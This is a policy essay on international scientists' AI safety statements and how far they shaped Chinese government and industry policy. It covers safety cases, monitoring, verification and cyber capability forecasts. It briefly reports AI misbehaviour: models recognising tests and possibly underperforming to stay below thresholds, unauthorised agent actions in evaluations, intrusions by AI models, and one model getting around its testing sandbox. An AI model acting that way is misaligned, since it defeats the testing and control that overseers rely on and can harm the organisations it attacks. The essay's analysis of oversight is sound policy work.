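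Some safety research is easy to carve out, such as incident reports, which rival governments can share without giving much away. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder, because evaluators who compare their best tests of cyberattack skill are more or less exchanging working attacks. The signatories did not say where the carve-out should end.

### One model's path through the Venice scheme

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains the most detailed enforcement scheme in the series. Suppose a company trains a model called Heron.

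The company registers Heron with its national AI safety authority and regularly tests it for dangerous abilities, as the law requires. The authority has set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability below a red line that trigger stricter checks. For the red line on replication, the threshold might be completing half of the steps a model needs to copy itself to another machine. (The figure is invented, as the scientists gave none.) Heron completes a fifth of the steps, so limited testing is enough and the company can release the model.

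A year later, Heron 2 completes 60 per cent. The company must now give the authority a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. The Venice signatories wanted a "high-confidence" safety case, meaning a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. For very advanced systems, it should also cover the company's incentives and lines of responsibility. Independent auditors get enough access to staff, systems and records to check the company's claims. States could also forbid the company to deploy Heron 2, or even to train it further, until outside experts approve the safety case. The power to stop further training matters because a model can do damage from inside the company, as the break-ins of 2026 showed.

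If the experts approve, Heron 2 goes on sale and monitoring begins. Automated systems assess its behaviour, a central database records incidents, and the authorities learn where operators have built it into critical systems. Other software checks that the assumptions of the safety case still hold, and shuts the model down safely if they do not. For example, if the safety case assumes that Heron 2 has no internet access, a single successful connection to an outside server would trigger a shutdown. Anthropic's incidents began when this same assumption failed, and such a check might have prevented them with fairly little effort.

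Other countries take part through an international body where the national authorities meet. This body would ensure that every state adopts minimum requirements for registration, disclosure and tripwires (agreed danger signs that trigger a response). States that fell short could lose access to markets. A rival government may still doubt what it is told about Heron 2. Verification is meant to let that government check for itself that the test results are genuine, that the promised safeguards are in place and that the other side has declared its large training runs. IDAIS names independent audits, software audit trails and mechanisms built into AI chips as possible methods.

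The scientists asked for verification methods that preserve privacy, so that inspectors would not learn the company's secrets. This resembles Yao's millionaires' problem, except that the secret is a model's weights rather than a fortune. Cryptography can in principle show that a particular model got a particular score on a test without revealing the model, but it cannot show that the test measured the danger.

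The scheme also depends on the company running Heron 2 itself. If the company publishes the weights instead, anyone who downloads them can switch off the monitoring and the automatic shutdown. The Venice statement has no separate rule for open-weight models.

### A safety case nobody can write yet

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to write a high-confidence safety case for a system like Heron 2. Aircraft engineers can estimate the probability of a crash because they know how parts fail, how often, and which failures tend to occur together. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how large language models fail.

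Testing alone will not provide the number. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* test conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. A tester therefore needs about three million conversations without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million. A service that just met this standard would still fail about a hundred times a day if it handled a hundred million conversations daily. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both.

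The signatories largely conceded the point, writing that the science needed to control such systems does not exist yet and that tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. They proposed a set of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies, which should grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. They did not specify a sum or say who would run the funds.

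This is a reasonable answer if the research finishes before the models arrive. If it does not, the rule, read literally, bars the release of every model above the threshold. That amounts to a moratorium, which the signatories did not call for. Regulators could instead accept weaker arguments and still call them safety cases. This seems more likely, because a government that wants a strong AI industry will find it easier to relax a standard of proof than to ban the industry's best products.

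### Shanghai: from future danger to present evidence

The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the fourth meeting, on deception, from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before WAIC. The signatories, including Xudong Pan, who worked on the Fudan replication experiments, wrote that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI noted the change of tense from the earlier statements, which had described such risks largely as future ones.

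"Propensity" is the stronger word because it refers to what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to deceive. The signatories gave several examples and case studies. Most of the public evidence at the time came from staged experiments like *Nuclear Deployed* and had the same limits.

Evidence has since appeared from less contrived settings. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) recounts that on 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during controlled cyber evaluations. The actions caused no known harm. They are more relevant to control than to honesty, since an unauthorised action need not involve deceiving anyone.

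The scientists made three demands in Shanghai. Developers should use rigorous evaluations, attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring before and after release to show that their systems are safe. The world should agree on verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards. And researchers should work on systems that are safe by design. On safe design, the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board suggests in its brief on AI deception, published by United Nations University, that better incentives, more truthful training and limits on autonomy may reduce deception, but it warns that systems may adapt in response.

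The red lines shifted from what AI can do towards what it does, since the Shanghai lines are for "actions AI must never take". A deceptive model can fake good conduct, so the usefulness of these lines depends almost entirely on whether they are "verifiable".

### Models that suspect a test

Testing has become less informative since the Shanghai meeting. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among its authors, had warned that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might deteriorate, including audits before release, monitoring in use and the investigation of incidents.

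A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would, so recognition does not prove bad faith. But testers can no longer assume that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. Without that assumption, even three million clean test conversations would not support the calculation a quantitative safety case needs.

This is a serious problem for a regime built on the Venice and Shanghai statements, because such a regime relies heavily on tests. Tests of ability are more reliable than tests of conduct, but a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform to stay below an early-warning threshold. Regulators would do well to rely more on limits that work regardless of the model's goals, such as restricting what it can reach and who can use it. The scientists proposed several such limits in London, though they wrote them to stop human attackers.

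### London: attackers without a state

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt with criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors who use AI for attacks. Loss of control appears only near the end of the statement, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". The immediate cause of the new emphasis was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which that month became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network. AISI found that it finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

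The subject also suits diplomacy, because Beijing and Washington both have reason to fear a gang that can switch off a power grid, and neither has to accuse the other to say so. The Chinese text, which Tsinghua AIR published alongside the English, defines non-state actors as those acting without a government's authorisation. This definition excludes hackers who work for an intelligence service, which presumably made agreement easier. The signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

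They forecast that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". Some damage is now "likely" in the English version and hard to avoid in the Chinese. The closing appeal differs more oddly, with trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake in the English but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. Neither pair of numbers is reliable as an estimate.

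On cyberattacks, the scientists wanted governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They called for a "legal compact" to set these rules because they thought voluntary commitments were not enough, but they did not specify whether it should be a contract, a statute or a treaty. During the delay, vetted defenders would get early access to the model to repair the weaknesses it finds. After release, the developer would verify the identity of anyone using the model's most dangerous abilities and monitor for misuse.

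On biology, they asked for two measures that deserve explanation:

- Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen it. They compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and refuse suspicious ones. This works at the point where a design becomes a physical thing, so it does not matter which model helped with the design, or whether a person or an AI agent placed the order. Screening has to be mandatory everywhere, because an attacker will look for the supplier that does not do it. A new pathogen that resembles nothing on the list could still get through.
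- Developers of open-weight models would filter their training data, removing the most dangerous biological knowledge before training starts. Training a model to refuse is a weak protection once people have the weights, since they can train the refusals away. A model that never learned the material is harder to misuse, at least until somebody teaches it. The signatories accepted that filtering only slows things down, and asked governments to help secure the most worrying pathogen data.

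There is no equivalent filter for cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees attack skills as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Filtering out everything useful for finding software flaws would produce a model that programs poorly. The London statement therefore offers little beyond testing and delay for open-weight models with strong cyber skills.

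### The cyber forecast after eight months

The forecast runs until April 2027. For it to come true, AI systems must have attack skills that used to require a state, and people with few resources must be able to use them.

Frontier models' cyber skills have improved quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks these models can complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. The new estimate implies nearly a sixfold increase per year, up from less than threefold under AISI's November 2025 estimate of a doubling every eight months.

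The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a company network. AISI cautions that its simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and that a model is not penalized for setting off an alert.

Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside test on real software and hardware, in which the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite"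 class.

The signatories therefore look largely right about skill. It is less clear whether they are right about access, because these tests measure what a model can do, not who can get it to do so. Developers put safeguards between their models and ordinary customers, and OpenAI stepped up its testing of those safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. A small criminal group would have to get round the safeguards, steal the weights, or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability.

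Open-weight models may soon reach Mythos Preview's level in cyber tests. In 2025 AISI found that they were six to ten months behind the frontier in these tests, and its later tests showed a narrower gap. But it warned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If they do, even with the 2025 lag they would reach Mythos Preview's level between October 2026 and February 2027, within the forecast's year.

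Whether the forecast comes true therefore depends a good deal on what "certain state-level capabilities" means. If Mythos Preview's level in April 2026 is enough, it may well come true on time. If the phrase means breaking into well-defended networks, AISI's tests on simulated networks can't show whether it has come true, and no test of a model shows an actual gang breaking in against defenders who fight back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes criminals and state-linked groups using AI to assist their operations, which is some way short of an amateur doing what once took an intelligence service. The lag also gives defenders some months to fix the flaws that the best closed models can find. A large software company can fix a lot in that time, but a hospital with old equipment may not even have started.

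### What changed over five statements

| Statement | When the danger comes | Main addition | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | "In the coming decades" | Registration, audits, a third of research budgets for safety | Shutting down systems that cross a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Within our lifetimes" | Five red lines | Loss of market access |
| Venice, September 2024 | "At any time" | Early-warning thresholds, safety cases, verification | Expert approval, an international body, market access |
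| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some systems "already" undermine control | Red lines for conduct, safety by design | Verification and an international body |
| London, April 2026 | "Within the next year", for cyberattacks | Access controls, DNA screening, filtered training data | A "legal compact" on testing and delay |

The Oxford signatories had human extinction in mind, while those in London were thinking of hospitals and power grids, so the dates are not forecasts of the same event. Still, within three years the scientists came to write about AI as a present problem.

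Throughout the series they held that developers should not be the only judges of whether their systems are safe, that dangerous models need testing before release, and that China and the West must work together on this. Misuse and loss of control appear in all five statements, although the balance between them shifts. The demand for a third of research budgets became "a significant fraction" in Venice, and the London statement sets no share.

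The London statement also leaves out the red lines, the international body and the plan for states to verify one another's claims. Each leading country would instead build its own capacity to test models and share information about threats. Governments can start on that without a treaty, but they could not check whether another country's tests are any good.

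## What influence the scientists have had on Chinese policy

The five statements are not binding, so they matter only if people with power act on them. The Chinese signatories have better access to such people than most scientists do. It is harder to show that this access has changed anything, because China makes policy in private and officials rarely name the advisers they listened to. Outsiders have to judge from who met whom, whose wording appears in official texts, and what the government and the companies did afterward.

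### Meetings, lectures and a letter

Senior officials heard the Beijing statement from the people who had just signed it. In July 2025, shortly before WAIC, Yao and Hinton met a more senior official, Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft, were also at the meeting. During the conference Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI, in its *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), thought it likely that Hinton raised loss of control, as he did in his speeches that week, but the official summaries mention no specific risk. Chen's published remarks about "coordinating development with safety" and building global governance together were general enough that he could have made them to any visitor.

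A scientist can reach the whole leadership by lecturing at a Politburo study session. By mid-2025 the Politburo had held two on AI, and neither invitation to lecture went to Yao or his Tsinghua colleagues. Wen Gao gave the first lecture, and Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the second in April 2025. Three months later Zheng said at WAIC that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI notes that he had not spoken publicly on the subject before. The worry has clearly spread beyond Yao's circle, which is good for the circle but makes it harder to attribute anything the leaders say to Yao's group.

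The scientists can also express their views in the Party's own press. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* printed a conversation about why the world is paying attention to superintelligence, between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, who signed the Oxford statement.

Xi's letter to Yao of 11 June 2024 is the most famous sign of favour, but it says little about policy. Xi was replying to a letter in which, according to Xinhua (2024), Yao described his twenty years of teaching and research in China and promised to contribute to the nation's "great rejuvenation". In the published reply, Xi praised Yao's patriotism, teaching and research, and asked him to keep developing a Chinese way of training innovators and to help the country become self-reliant in science and technology. He did not mention AI safety. The letter may still have helped Yao when he gave his "new species" speech about three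 weeks later, since few people in China would want to attack a man whom Xi had just publicly praised.

### CnAISDA

The circle's most tangible achievement is CnAISDA. Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted its launch in February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris. (MIRI dates the founding to June 2025, the month in which Singer and colleagues published their study of it.)

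CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. Besides Tsinghua and Qi Zhi, it includes BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that evaluates models and helps write standards. It also includes the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry and, unlike the others, has little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suspect it may be there to argue for development. By using a network, the government avoided choosing among several groups that wanted to be China's AI safety institute.

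Tsinghua is at the centre of CnAISDA, whose listed address and telephone number are both there. MIRI counts Yao, Xue and Zeng among CnAISDA's leaders. Fu Ying has been its public advocate, although its website does not list her.

Its main job is to represent China in talks with other countries' institutes, and it also advises the government. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas its British counterpart had started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 people. It did not test frontier models, though several members did. A month later it ran WAIC's first plenary session on safety, where an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, confirmed that it had government support. The members seem to have continued to do the testing. Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible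 AI Conversation* that China had begun to invest more in AI safety, and gave the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks as his example.

The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris borrows from the IDAIS statements, in places almost word for word. The Beijing signatories had wanted governments to curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models, and CnAISDA wanted the world to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". It also asked for red lines and, like the Venice signatories, for "early warning thresholds", which it wanted for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version is weaker and asks for early warning of such systems without mentioning thresholds. CnAISDA's name also puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese.

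This is the clearest case of IDAIS ideas reaching a state-backed body. But largely the same people are behind both texts, so the borrowing shows what officials were willing to let these scientists say abroad, not that the officials agreed with it.

### The official texts in order

In October 2023 Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which includes a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Oxford statement cannot be the source, because its signatories released it later that month. Sheehan thinks the phrase echoes the 2021 ethical norms from Xue's committee at the science ministry. This is the strongest link between an official text and a member of the circle, because it connects a named person, a document and a nearly identical phrase. It still isn't proof, since many committees could have come up with the same phrase.

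In July 2024, Party leaders met at the Third Plenum to set economic and social policy for the next five years. Their decision includes a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese word for safety here, *anquan* (安全), also means security, so it can cover a model that escapes its operators' control, a hacked server or a chatbot that criticises the Party. Sheehan argues that the leaders seem to have had large-scale public dangers in mind, because the clause appears among measures on disasters, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while the content of generative AI is covered elsewhere. The official explainer made the meaning less clear by listing jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. The only connection between the clause and the Beijing statement is that the clause came four months later.

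In September 2024 a safety framework issued under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, was explicit about at least one risk. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), its drafters could not rule out that future AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In 2025 they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Copying and power seeking are also two of the Beijing red lines, but both were already common in the international literature by 2024, so the drafters could have taken them from there.

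In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. The agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, named "operational loss of control" as a risk, and said that users should keep the final decision. These guidelines deal more directly with daily engineering than anything else in the series. No public evidence links them to Yao's group.

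At WAIC on 17 July 2026, Xi himself called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Monitoring, warning and emergency response had already appeared together in the official summary of the April 2025 study session, where Zheng lectured, so that session is the nearest traceable source for them.

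Specialists disagreed about what Xi meant. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments published by DigiChina at Stanford, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called it his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. But she doubted that China's leaders are worried about alignment as safety researchers use the word. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and an essay in the Party's theory journal the day before had discussed preserving human judgement and power more broadly. Her best evidence that they might be worried about alignment was Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, which may refer to flaws in the models themselves.

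That November the same journal, *Qiushi*, published a much more explicit article, Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). It said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi*'s website ran the passage again on 27 November, so it was unlikely to have been a mistake. The passage also weakens Arcesati's doubt, because it describes what alignment researchers worry about, AI with goals nobody intended.

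But it is one sentence in a long essay, and it comes after deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. The author cites Xi and no scientist. The author also calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross but doesn't list them, and "red line" is a common phrase in official Chinese. "Intelligence explosion" had already appeared in Gao's 2021 paper. The author recommends starting international cooperation with low-sensitivity subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, whereas the IDAIS scientists want to start with the most dangerous ones.

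### Explanations that need no scientists

China's leaders had other reasons to say most of this. One is the fear of exclusion from global rule-making, which Sheehan suggests may have led China to attend the 2023 summit in Britain. Another is the state of Chinese technology. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) describes a policy that has moved between growth and control since 2017, depending on how strong China believes its technology and economy to be. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, reasons similarly about Xi's speech. In Lu's account, leaders saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but now that the models are near the frontier, China needs to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their concerns.

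These explanations account well for the timing but less well for the content, and CnAISDA is the best example. A wish to take part in international discussions explains why China wanted an institute. But France and India also announced institutes, in January 2025, and Singer and colleagues found that neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. China's institute did discuss it, and the obvious difference is that Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu had spent years on the subject and were available to do the work.

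Growth still comes first in Chinese policy. Policy advisers often quote a Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which can justify delaying nearly any strict rule. Singer and colleagues seem broadly right to conclude that the scientists have helped shape the discussion of AI safety and may be influencing the leadership, but that the state probably backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global talks.

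MIRI is more hopeful and reads the Chinese statements as showing a consistent willingness to coordinate. Its memo lists Yao's and Zeng's warnings alongside those of Xi and other officials, which makes the government look more alarmed than it does in its own texts. The memo is also a collection of statements, and a government can easily say it is willing to cooperate before anyone has proposed terms.

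### Do shared warnings lead to cooperation?

The sharpest criticism of these efforts comes from inside Tsinghua. Dong Ting (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an essay on the website of Fu Ying's centre, observes that scientists keep agreeing on the dangers and signing declarations, and then their countries go back to competing. Dong argues that warnings about risk become part of that competition. Nobody can prove which AI risk is the greatest in the way they can measure a nuclear weapon's blast yield, and whoever gets their own definition accepted gains an advantage in markets and diplomacy. In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley indispensable, European talk of trustworthy AI favours Europe's experience as a regulator, and China's slogan that AI safety is a global public good challenges Western dominance.

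The last example is awkward for IDAIS. Xue led the drafting of a Chinese paper on AI safety as a global public good in July 2024, and two months later the Venice signatories made the phrase their headline. On Dong's view, a national talking point had become a scientific consensus. It may also be a sensible idea that happens to suit China. Dong accepts that the risks can be real whoever defines them, and the 2026 break-ins affected real companies. Dong's argument does explain why agreement among scientists doesn't automatically lead to agreement among governments.

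Xiao Qian, deputy director of the same centre, views such meetings more favourably. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) reports that Chinese and American experts have kept talking about loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks, and about what each side means by its terms. Xiao claims only that these talks reduce misunderstanding. A government that suffers an AI-driven cyberattack may be unable to tell a malfunction from a hostile act, and it helps to have discussed this beforehand. Defenders of Track II dialogue usually add that the experts prepare ideas that officials can use later.

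The first official talks on AI between the two countries, in Geneva in 2024, gave that theory little support. Singer recounts that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. China had plenty of people who could have discussed those risks, including its own signatories of the Beijing statement, but it didn't send them. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden did agree that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The talks between Fu's centre and American think tanks may have helped, but the two nuclear powers had reason enough to agree without them.

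The exchanges of 2026 have gone better. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations. The two sides planned a communication channel and another round of talks in November, according to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). On 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, President Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". The short Chinese record of the meeting adds little.

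The channel is the part that most resembles the experts' work. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wants each side to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents with its models. Xiao had called in May for better communication about major AI incidents. In July 2025 two Tsinghua institutes, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups had held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. Officials probably took up the idea later because models had arrived that could break into banks and power grids. In September China's state security minister named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model as serious risks to the country's infrastructure. The channel is still mostly an intention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who would staff it or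 what would follow an alert.

In the same autumn, geopolitics quickly overshadowed a safety proposal. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and tighter export controls on China. The Chinese foreign ministry called it "fearmongering". In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about the treatment of China and barely mentioned the slowdown. Chinese technologists and policy experts tended to be sceptical of a slowdown rather than reject it, and some influential policy people told Sheehan and Zhuang privately that they were interested in it as one possible response. If Yao's circle has influence, it would show in conversations like these, though outsiders can't see them until a government acts on them.

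### What the companies did

The strongest evidence that the scientists influenced industry comes from Zhipu AI. Its chief executive signed the Beijing statement in March 2024. That May, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, before any other Chinese company did. Signatories promised to set risk thresholds at which they would take protective measures. MiniMax and 01.AI signed in 2025. Kai-Fu Lee, the head of 01.AI, had heard the scientists present the Beijing statement. But companies that want foreign customers also have commercial reasons to sign.

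Many more companies have joined a domestic version. Seventeen signed in December 2024, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, and five more had joined by July 2025, when CnAISDA released a revised text at its plenary. Signatories commit to measures such as safety teams, testing and data security, and the revised text adds a commitment to prevent risks "in frontier fields". Concordia AI notes that the text does not specify those risks and that the companies' disclosures are rather generic. None of the text's seven headings concerns a threshold at which a company must act.

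Xue described the thinking behind this to an American audience in April 2026, at a discussion transcribed in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He said that government and companies should identify risks together, and that regulators should avoid heavy punishment where it may not work, except when there is a clear danger to the public. This approach is much gentler than the Beijing statement he signed, which would deny market access to countries with inadequate rules.

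Chinese developers have also kept releasing powerful open-weight models since the London meeting, and Xi reaffirmed support for open-source AI at WAIC. The scientists never asked China to stop these releases, and they disagree among themselves about openness, so this is not clearly a defeat for them. When CnAISDA launched, Fu Ying argued against Bengio that openness makes problems easier to find, even if it also makes misuse easier. She can now point to July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The company analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (which calls itself Z.AI abroad), because the more restricted American models proved less useful.

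The London signatories asked for models to be tested before release, and for release to be delayed if a model's cyber skills were too dangerous. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched its Kimi K3 model to coincide with WAIC that July. The Straits Times reports that in August, weeks after its release, the model got around the sandbox in which the UK AI Security Institute was testing it.
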